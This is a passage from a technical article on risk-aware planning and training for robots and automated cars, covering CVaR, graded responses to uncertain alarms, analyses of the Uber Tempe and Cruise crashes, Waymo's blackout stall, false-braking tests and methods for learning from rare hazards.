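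A chance constraint is easier to explain and to check, because a team only has to define failure and limit how often it may happen. It suits cases in which every failure is about equally bad. When severity varies, it can be dangerous because it ignores how bad each failure is. The 1% limit allows plan A whether the crash loses 1,000 or a billion, and a planner that picks the quickest permitted plan will choose it.

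The limit also has to cover the right period. A robot that accepts a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Separate limits for each hazard can hide a combined risk, just as a probability floor can. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of two combined losses is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs.

A planner can still use CVaR to enforce a chance constraint. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that limiting CVaR also limits the chance of failure, but the reverse is not true. If the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes is no more than 10, the loss can exceed 10 at most 1% of the time. The reverse fails for Plan A, which has only a 0.1% chance of failure but a CVaR of 100.

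Worst-case planning doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when nobody can estimate them. It works well if engineers can set believable bounds on what might happen, as in the earlier method that assumes a hidden road user never exceeds a set speed. Without such bounds, almost any plan could lead to disaster. In Akella and colleagues' example, a rescue robot that plans for the worst case may find no acceptable route through the rubble, while one that plans for the average case may get stuck there.

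A team could combine these measures. It would choose plans by expected loss, counting the full harm of a crash, and reject any plan whose CVaR exceeds a limit. This would keep routine decisions efficient and still protect against a badly underestimated disaster.

### Where to apply CVaR

A robot that cannot observe everything faces uncertainty about what is around it now as well as about what will happen next. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, distinguish three places where a planner can apply CVaR:

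- **The total loss of a whole plan.** This is the closest to what designers usually care about, but it is hard to compute because the planner has to track the full distribution of losses.
- **What the robot might learn next.** The planner applies CVaR again at every step, which is easier to compute. This is iterated CVaR.
- **The present state.** At each step, the planner looks at the worst fraction of states the robot might be in, then averages over the future as usual.

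Iterated CVaR can become far more pessimistic than its chosen risk level suggests. Suppose a crash with a loss of 1,000 happens only if three things go wrong in a row, each with a probability of 10%, and the robot sees each one as it happens. The expected loss is 1, and CVaR over the worst 10% of total losses is 10. Iterated CVaR, which applies the same 10% level at every step, treats each mishap as certain and gives 1,000.

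Applying CVaR to the present state avoids this build-up. It also lets engineers keep an existing planner and change only how it calculates the immediate loss. For a car beside a van, the calculation would concentrate on the states in which a child is already there. The drawback is that this method gives only ordinary weight to a danger the robot will see clearly when it arises, such as a visible car that may later swerve.

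### Too few samples in the tail

A cautious measure such as CVaR still needs a sampling method that draws disasters often enough. With 100 ordinary futures, the worst 1% is a single future, and 90% of the time it won't be a crash. The planner then estimates plan A's CVaR as zero and drives on. In most of the remaining cases, the sample contains one crash and the estimate is 1,000, ten times the true value. If the planner instead draws the crash 20% of the time and applies the weights, the estimate averages 100, with a typical error of about 20.

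Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, offer another way to estimate extreme tails. They fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in the sample and extend it to losses the sample doesn't contain. This is reasonable when disasters are larger versions of common events, as a violent gust is a stronger version of ordinary wind. It is unlikely to work for a child behind a van, because hundreds of uneventful passes provide almost no information about how bad a collision would be.

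Iterated CVaR has the same difficulty. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), Pariente and Indelman prove bounds on the planner's error that loosen as the tail gets smaller and the plan gets longer. Their method for the present state avoids the build-up of error over steps, but it still needs enough samples to represent the dangerous part of the belief.

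### Results with robots

Most of the recent evidence comes from simulation. Pariente and Indelman built iterated CVaR into two existing planners and compared them with the originals on a pursuit game and a navigation task, over 200 episodes each. Iterated CVaR was 17% to 51% lower with the new planners. They were designed to reduce it, so the result shows that the method works as intended but not that a robot would crash less often. Pariente and Indelman also estimated iterated CVaR from five outcomes per step, so the worst 10% was just the single worst outcome. Each planner had four seconds to choose an action, which is far too long for a car in traffic.

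The planner in *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) adds the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a learned terrain risk to the cost of reaching the goal. A route that is usually passable but occasionally terrible therefore scores worse than it would if the planner used only the average risk.

*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) tested CVaR against the average more directly. Its planner samples how moving obstacles might behave over the next few moments, then scores each speed and direction the robot could take by progress minus the CVaR of the danger. This is meant to keep the robot out of gaps that are about to close. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen command and can replace it. The table shows results from 60 simulated runs per method.

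| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR with the filter | 100% | 0% |
| Average danger with the filter | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| CVaR without the filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |

Planning with CVaR instead of the average changed the result by one collision in 60 runs, which could easily be chance. The filter made a much larger difference. In another simulation, adding it to a standard navigation program raised the success rate from 53% to 97% without any CVaR planning.

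The full version of RCSP, which also updates its estimates of how obstacles move, took about 0.54 seconds per decision. A car at 25 km/h would travel 3.7 metres in that time. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots moving among obstacles, two well-established planners reached the goal more often than RCSP. Han and Zhu therefore recommend adding RCSP to existing navigation software rather than replacing that software.

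## Responding to uncertain alarms without freezing

A planner that weighs a rare hazard correctly may still have only crude ways to respond to it. A car that can only continue or brake hard must often choose between ignoring a small chance of disaster and making a dangerous stop that is probably unnecessary.

Suppose a car's software raises an alarm about something at the roadside, and 1% of such alarms are real. A crash would do 10,000 units of harm. Earlier examples assigned 1 unit to a needless hard stop, which may suit an empty street, but on a fast road with a lorry close behind, a hard stop could cause another crash. Suppose a hard stop there does 200 units of harm and always prevents the crash the alarm warns of. Easing off the accelerator does 5 units of harm and halves the expected harm from that crash.

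| Response | Cost of responding | Expected crash loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ease off | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Brake hard | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The car should ease off, even though 99% of these alarms are false. If it could only brake hard or carry on, it should carry on.

For an alarm with probability p of being real, the totals are 10,000p for ignoring it, 5 + 5,000p for easing off and 200 for braking hard. Easing off has the lowest total when p is between 0.1% and 3.9%, and braking hard has the lowest total above that. Without the option of easing off, the car should brake hard from 2%. Having the milder option lets the car act on much weaker evidence, but it also raises the evidence needed for braking hard.

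Easing off also gives the car time to take a second reading. Suppose this reading flags 90% of real hazards and 9% of harmless objects. If it flags this object, the chance of a real hazard rises to about 9%, and the car should brake hard. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and easing off is enough. If the car can still stop in time after the second reading, the expected total for this plan is about 30, compared with 55 for easing off without one.

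Designers can extend the method by ranking responses from mild and reversible (looking again, slowing gently, moving over) to drastic (braking hard, swerving), and giving each its own threshold. A mild response must leave the more drastic ones available and come early enough to work, because slowing gently does almost nothing to protect a child who appears six metres ahead.

### The crash in Tempe

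On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the sequence of events. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph, and the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's software had a way to avoid overreacting to false alarms, but it had no mild response to use while the evidence was still weak.

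| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
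| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software used an object's past positions and a goal that depended on its label to predict where the object would go. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. Each time this happened, it treated a woman who had been walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object with no history of movement.

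The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its design did not account for jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software then classified the situation as an emergency and suppressed its own braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for braking force to build up faster than a set limit.

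Uber called this pause "action suppression". It gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

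Removing the pause alone might not have saved her. Based on the speeds the NTSB published, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 34 mph, because those limits made the braking force build slowly. Under the looser build-up limit that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

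The car could have braked much more gently if it had started earlier. When the label began switching at 3.8 seconds, the car could have started slowing at 3 m/s², less than half its limit, and stopped at about the point of impact. The switching was a reason to slow down because it showed that the software could not identify a large object near the car's path.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. From September 2016 to the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not report how many of those followed unnecessary braking. But the pause was the same length in every emergency, however long the evidence had been building up.

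After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften unavoidable collisions, and kept an object's past positions when its label changed. It ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but this is weak evidence about faster roads because the company was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

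### The person in the driver's seat

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she looked down towards her phone for a long period as the car approached the pedestrian. She looked up about a second before impact, started steering 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

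The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

That tendency is predictable. The system had last prompted her to take over more than 19 minutes earlier, and she was on her second lap of the same route. Her job was like the searches for rare targets described earlier, but with far rarer targets. Uber's design also gave her almost no help, because it relied on her to act during the one-second pause but sounded the alert only when the pause ended.

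An alert when the label started switching would have given her almost four seconds. Such alerts would usually have been false, so a quiet signal or gentle slowing might have been better than a siren. Staged alerts could also keep operators watching, as the extra targets did in the letter searches, but that benefit would need to be tested in driving.

Backups that don't depend on human attention are also worth keeping. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on priority rules.

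### Robots that freeze

Robots can also do harm by responding too much. In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem. When a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours even though a person could walk through.

Uncertainty about where people will go can make a robot freeze. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a gap of 1.2 metres between them, and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. If the planner allows for each of them to drift into the gap at 0.2 metres per second, the predicted gap becomes too narrow after 1.5 seconds. Worst-case planning makes freezing more likely because it assumes the largest possible drift.

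Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions of each person's path would not stop the robot from freezing. If the gap between two people were 0.5 metres and the planner predicted both paths perfectly, the robot still wouldn't fit. In practice, each person would move over a few centimetres to let it pass, as people do for one another. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together, using a model in which people and robot all adjust to avoid collisions.

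Relying on people to move out of a robot's way is risky because some of them can't. A toddler, a person looking at a phone or a wheelchair user with no room to turn may not move aside, and a child hidden behind a van cannot respond to a car they haven't seen. The robot can test whether people will make room by edging forward at a speed from which it can stop almost at once, then continue if they do and wait if they don't.

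### Phantom braking and ignored warnings

Phantom braking, when a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, can surprise the driver behind. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, and it opened a similar one into Hondas the same month. Complaints are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens, since most drivers never file one.

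The second of two experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* suggests that drivers who hear some false warnings may ignore the real ones too. In the first, 46 drivers watched road videos that all contained a hazard. Beeps half a second before the hazard began helped them locate it about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though a fifth of the hazards in that session came without a beep. The second added videos with no hazard, some of which also had beeps.

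Drivers therefore seemed to tolerate missing warnings better than false ones. But the second experiment also made hazards less common, which could account for some of the change. Drivers were also already finding most hazards without help. Real collision warnings seem useful despite false alarms, since the same paper cites studies of police records that link the warnings to fewer crashes.

An advantage of automatic brakes is that the car can slow gently on weak evidence without sounding a warning, and warn the driver only when the evidence is strong enough that they should act on it.

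### The San Francisco stall

Asking a person for help when in doubt can become disruptive if many robots do it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions one Saturday, but a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. The company did not report how many cars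 stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not give a success rate.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would keep about eight people busy. If each car made ten requests an hour, the fleet would need more than 80 people, and with fewer the queue would keep growing. Teams that plan for average demand would have too few staff during a power cut, because it makes all the cars uncertain about the same thing at once.

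Stopping also does more harm when many cars do it at once. Hundreds of stationary cars can block fire engines in an earthquake, whereas one is a nuisance. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that officials in Austin, Texas, have also complained that Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo responds to such reports by saying that incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

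Waymo's remedy is to alert its whole fleet to a power cut, so that a car arriving at a dark traffic light needs less confirmation. This is sensible because a dark light is hard to interpret on a normal day but expected during a blackout. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, so cars need a safe default for when no answer can reach them. Making cars more decisive is also risky, and Waymo has had to recall software that let cars pass stopped school buses.

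### When the fallback causes the injury

Many automated cars respond to trouble by seeking a "minimal risk condition", which usually means coming to a stable stop, often after pulling over. This may not be the safest response. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timeline of the crash from two reports Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman first, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath.

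The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car reached 7.7 mph before it detected a slipping wheel and stopped. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. The manoeuvre was also pointless. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* explains that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software didn't register this because its estimated location was wrong.

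After any collision, staying put is the easiest response for a car to reverse. Suppose that blocking the lane for a minute while a remote worker checks the cameras does 5 units of harm, and dragging someone does 10,000. The car should then wait if the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1 in 2,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify has far too little evidence to put the chance that low. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier stalled robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly, but there is no direct evidence of this.

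A milder response before the collision might also have helped. The woman had walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. The software then predicted paths for her and the other car that could collide, but it did not account for that possibility. Even after the other car hit her, the Cruise car continued at about 18 mph.

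She entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it. At 18.4 mph, and braking at 7 m/s², the car had about 0.2 seconds to react and still stop in time. At 13.5 mph, it would have had about 0.65 seconds. It sent its braking command after about 0.53 seconds, so if it had only stopped accelerating when she left its lane, it might have stopped before reaching her, or hit her much more slowly.

The commissioned investigation concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was enough warning to take more care. Koopman's argument is stronger, because a likely accident a few feet away was a reason to slow down even if the car could not predict that the woman would land in its lane.

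### Testing for false braking

US regulators have included a limit on false alarms in a safety standard, although carmakers do not have to meet it yet. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In the main tests, the vehicle must warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching a car ahead or a pedestrian dummy. In one test, a child-sized dummy walks out at 5 km/h from behind two stationary cars while the vehicle approaches at up to 50 km/h.

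There are two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The vehicle drives towards a steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks, which can look like an obstacle to radar.
- It drives between two parked cars with 4.5 metres between them.

In each test, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) to what the driver applies. This limit allows a graded response, since a car can ease off or brake gently and still pass. A false warning does not fail the test either, although the experiments with beeps suggest that false warnings also have drawbacks.

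Passing these tests is weak evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary driving. Each run covers about 111 metres, so a car that braked hard at random once every 1,000 km would do so in only about one run in 9,000. It would almost certainly pass, yet many owners would experience phantom braking every month. The tests can catch a system that regularly mistakes steel plates or parked cars for obstacles, but measuring rarer mistakes requires records from large fleets.

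Most manufacturers must meet the automatic emergency braking standard by September 1, 2029. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified some requirements and corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. The 2029 deadline still applies because the proposal is not final.

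According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The dispute is over how well automatic braking must work, since most buyers will get some form of it either way. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

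### Signs that a threshold is wrong

A robot can be right to act on alarms that are mostly false, so a high share of false alarms does not by itself mean that it is too cautious. A better check is how often the weakest alarms that led to each response turn out to be real. If the thresholds are right, this should be about 3.9% for borderline cases in which the car braked hard and about 0.1% for those in which it eased off. A much higher share means that the robot waits for too much evidence, and a much lower one means that it responds too readily.

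For that check, a fleet would need about 10,000 borderline cases of easing off to find ten real hazards. The check also has to count the hazards that easing off prevented, for instance by looking at whether a child did emerge after the car slowed down. Meanwhile, engineers can look for quicker signs.

A threshold is probably too high if:

- logs show that the robot detected an object seconds before it responded, as in Tempe
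- most of its responses to real hazards are drastic ones, with no milder response beforehand
- human operators often step in before the robot does
- it almost never has a false alarm, although it regularly passes places where people could be hidden.

A threshold is probably too low if:

- other vehicles often brake sharply behind the robot or run into it
- remote workers approve nearly every request without changing anything
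- owners switch the system off or drivers stop reacting to its warnings
- the robot gets stuck in places that people pass through easily.

Some robots both stop for nothing and react too late to real hazards. They are poor at telling hazards from harmless things, and a new alarm threshold cannot fix that. Uber had tried to control false alarms by delaying its self-driving car's response. If the software had kept the past positions of the woman the car hit each time it changed her label, it would have had better evidence that she was walking into the car's path.

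## Training on hazards the robot seldom meets

A robot that confuses hazards with harmless things usually needs better training, but ordinary training does little for rare hazards. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Suppose a child runs out in 1 of every 100,000 scenes and the network misses every child, with a loss of 10 on each of those scenes and 0.01 on each harmless one. The missed children add only 0.0001 to the average, so cutting the loss on harmless scenes by 2% would lower the average more than detecting every child.

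A million such scenes would also include only about ten children, far too few to represent every height, speed and style of clothing. A team can give those ten more weight in training, but it has to find or create more examples to teach the network about other children.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about those events. The problem gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it has fewer critical events to learn from.

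Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the average loss. Training software estimates it from a batch of examples at each step. Suppose the harmless examples push the parameters in random directions that cancel out over time, so only the critical ones carry useful information. An estimate that ignores the harmless examples is still right on average. If critical events make up a share p of the data, the ordinary estimate has at least 1/p times as much variance as the one that ignores harmless examples. For one-in-a-million events, its typical error is at least a thousand times as large.

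That figure assumes that critical and harmless examples produce gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. The ratio should shrink once the network handles ordinary driving well, because harmless scenes then produce small gradients.

According to Liu and Feng, harmless examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one in safety-critical perception, while existing rebalancing methods can handle only ratios below about a thousand to one. A team therefore has to start by finding more examples of hazards.

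### Mining logs for near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, and they show what a successful response looks like. In an earlier version of their article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that training needs both near misses and crashes. They add that much of a crash recording may be useless because it covers the time before the danger arises.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of difficult scenes that Waymo mined from its driving logs. In one trial, hand-written rules and an AI model reduced 6.39 million miles of driving to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. Driving models are scored from 4 to 10 on how closely their paths match paths that people rated highly. Fine-tuning a model on the dataset raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more camera views improved the score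 by the same amount.

Teams can also search for scenes with unusual contents. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each element of a scene by roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number that contain the element. An element in 10 of 100,000 images scores about 13 times as high as one in half of them. But rarity is a poor guide to danger, since a parade float would score highly and a parked van that might hide a child would score close to zero.

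Nexar, a dashcam company, used its existing collision-warning model to search millions of drives for risky clips, which human annotators then checked (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, *Beyond the Beep*, 2026). Clips that the model had confidently but wrongly flagged stayed in the training data as examples of harmless situations that look dangerous. A new model trained on this data had a false-positive rate of 4.6% on a public test, compared with 10.9% for the old one, and it did not miss more collisions. The researchers also changed other parts of the training, so better data may not explain the whole improvement.

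Even a 4.6% false-alarm rate could be far too high for daily use. The model classifies two seconds of video at a time, so checking each stretch once would produce about 80 false alarms an hour. Ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than the test clips, though.

A model is also a poor tool for finding hazards it fails to recognise. Nexar partly avoided this problem by searching separately for categories such as animal crossings and snow. The model detected 78.9% of animal collisions in advance, up from 66.1%, but this was still the lowest share among the ten groups tested.

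Recordings of people taking over from a car's software are another source of near misses, but drivers often take over late. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, trained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers in three Chinese cities. Copying the drivers' corrections raised the success rate in reconstructions of real scenes from 70.9% to 75.3%. The researchers then created alternative paths by starting the corrections earlier and varying the model's own plans, and trained a second network to choose among them. This raised the success rate to 81.6%.

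About 22% of the takeovers involved avoiding obstacles. Most of the others concerned navigation or lane changes, so the result is weak evidence about severe hazards. Moving a correction earlier can also place it before the hazard is visible. If a child steps out from behind a parked van and the driver brakes half a second later, moving the braking forward by a second teaches the car to brake for the van. That may be appropriate near a school, but elsewhere it could teach the car to brake for every parked vehicle.

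### Showing hazards more often

Once a team has some examples of hazards, it can oversample them, showing them to the network more often than they occur. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each hazard, with much the same effect. Raising hazards from 0.1% of the training examples to 20% requires showing each one about 250 times as often as each harmless scene. Nexar's team used a milder version, with two negative examples for every positive one.

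A network that sees the same few hazards hundreds of times may memorise them. It might learn to recognise one child in a red coat and still miss other children, so the team should keep some hazards out of training and test the network on those.

Oversampling also makes the network overestimate how common hazards are, much as probe trials seem to do for people. A team can prevent this by reducing each hazard's weight in proportion to the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That makes the gradient less noisy and keeps the probabilities right, but missed hazards again count for very little in the average loss. Alternatively, the team can leave the weights alone during training and correct the probabilities afterwards.

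### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose hazards made up 20% of the training examples, and the network reports a 90% chance of a hazard. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the real chance is only about 3.5%. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard:

1. A 90% probability is odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9.
2. The odds in the training data were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The evidence in this scene raised them to 9, so it multiplied them by 36.
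3. The true odds before looking are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. Multiplying by 36 gives 0.036.
4. Odds of 0.036 are a probability of 0.036/1.036, or about 3.5%.

For this network, the correction amounts to dividing the reported odds by about 250.

Skipping the correction makes the robot too cautious. In the previous section's fast-road example, the car should ease off when the chance of a hazard is between 0.1% and 3.9%, and brake hard above that. Those thresholds correspond to network outputs of 20% and 91%. A car that used the uncorrected outputs would brake hard at anything above 3.9%, an output that corresponds to a real chance of about 1 in 6,000. It would sometimes brake hard on evidence six times as likely to appear without a hazard as with one.

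The assumed prevalence must also match the place where the robot operates. The same 90% report corresponds to a 6.7% chance of a hazard where 1 scene in 500 contains one, but only a 0.04% chance where 1 in 100,000 does.

The correction fails if the evidence is less informative on the road than in training, which may happen when the training hazards are artificial. Suppose real children produce a 90% report only a quarter as often as generated ones do. The report then multiplies the odds of a child being present by 9 instead of 36, and the real chance is about 0.9%. Training on confusing look-alikes can cause the opposite error, making the corrected chance too low. If the look-alikes produce 90% reports ten times as often as ordinary harmless scenes do, the real chance on an ordinary road is about 26%.

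A team can check calibration by measuring how often the network gives each score in ordinary driving and how often it gives that score to real hazards. The second rate divided by the first is the factor by which the score should multiply the odds of a hazard. This estimate will be rough if the team has only a few dozen real hazards, even though harmless scenes are plentiful. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods of predicting such events tend to be too cautious or to miss them. They propose training in stages, with critical events making up more of the data at each stage.

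### Generated hazards

Simulators and video generators can supply examples of hazards that a fleet has not recorded. They can also make other people's recordings usable for training. A dashcam may film a rare event only through the windshield, but many driving models need several camera views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the dashcam moved and uses a video generator to create the missing views.

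They tested the method by fine-tuning Alpamayo R1, a driving model, and running it through rare events in a closed-loop simulator.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| Random drives | 11.1% |
| Random drives and rare events, all views recorded | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events, some views generated | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo scenes with generated views | 5.6% |

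Generated views did as well as recorded ones, but most of the improvement came from the random drives. The lower rates seem to represent two collisions and one collision in about 18 cases, so the differences between them could be chance.

The Waymo scenes may still have been a poor match for the test. The collision that returned happened at a complex junction, a category that includes people directing traffic. The original rare events included 62 examples of this, while the Waymo scenes had none. More data can therefore be less useful than data that resemble the hazards the robot will face.

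A generator also has to invent whatever the dashcam did not film. If a driver swerved to avoid a child at the side of the car, the generated side view may leave the child out, and the model would then learn to swerve for no visible reason.

### Adversarial traffic

An adversarial generator searches for behaviour by other road users that makes the robot fail, and the robot then trains on those cases. Ren and colleagues mention CAT, which adds adversarial traffic to recorded drives. They also describe World Engine, which generates dangerous interactions from fleet logs and has led to improvements in on-road tests. Teams can also use adversarial search to test a finished robot.

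This approach concentrates training on the robot's current weaknesses, but the easiest way to make a robot fail is to put it in a situation where it can't avoid failing. If a child appears 2 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h, the car can't stop in time. A car that trains on many such cases will learn to drive very slowly past everything. Liu and Feng similarly warn that overestimating how often other people behave dangerously leads to overcautious driving.

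Teams can reduce this problem by limiting simulated people to movements that real people make, and by mixing in plenty of ordinary traffic. They should also remove collisions that even a careful driver could not have avoided, while keeping those that the car could have prevented, for example by slowing down near a school.

### How a large penalty teaches a robot to stand still

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries different actions, usually in simulation, and learns from the rewards and penalties that follow. Designers often give collisions a very large penalty, which can teach the robot to avoid them by staying still.

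In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train an agent in a simple grid world. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and stepping on lava lost 1,000. About 94% of attempts had no lava. The agent could not see lava, but it received a code for the layout. The lava-free layout and the most likely lava layouts each had their own code, while all the rarest ones shared a single code. The agent could have learned to go straight to the goal when there was no lava and to go around the lava in the layouts it could identify, but it mostly learned to stay put.

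If we ignore the small rewards at each step, moving is worthwhile only when the agent steps on lava less than about 1% of the time. At 2%, it would lose an average of 20 points to lava and gain 9.8 from reaching the goal, so standing still looks better. An agent that stands still never gets the practice it needs to avoid lava.

Limiting the risk instead of penalising it may not help. An agent using a CVaR algorithm almost never moved either. Another, whose algorithm limited the expected cost of mistakes, found a good route but not the best one. Standing still satisfies any limit on collisions, so a team that sets one should also require minimum progress.

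The same thing could happen to a delivery robot with a collision penalty of 10,000. If it hits something on 1 in 100 passes early in training, each pass has an expected loss of 100, and the robot will stop unless passing is worth more than that. When it collides on only 1 in a million passes, the expected loss is 0.01, and a small reward for progress is enough. A team can get the robot through the early stage by starting with a policy that imitates human drivers, or by raising the penalty gradually to its full value. The final reward for progress should match the harm that delay causes, because too large a reward will lead the robot to risk people's lives.

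Including harmless look-alikes in the training data also discourages the robot from stopping every time. If every parked van in the simulator hides a child, stopping at every van is the best policy. If 999 in 1,000 hide nobody, and plastic bags blow out from behind some of them, a robot that always stops loses time on almost every pass. The robot can do better only by learning which signs make a child more likely.

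### Never repeating a catastrophe

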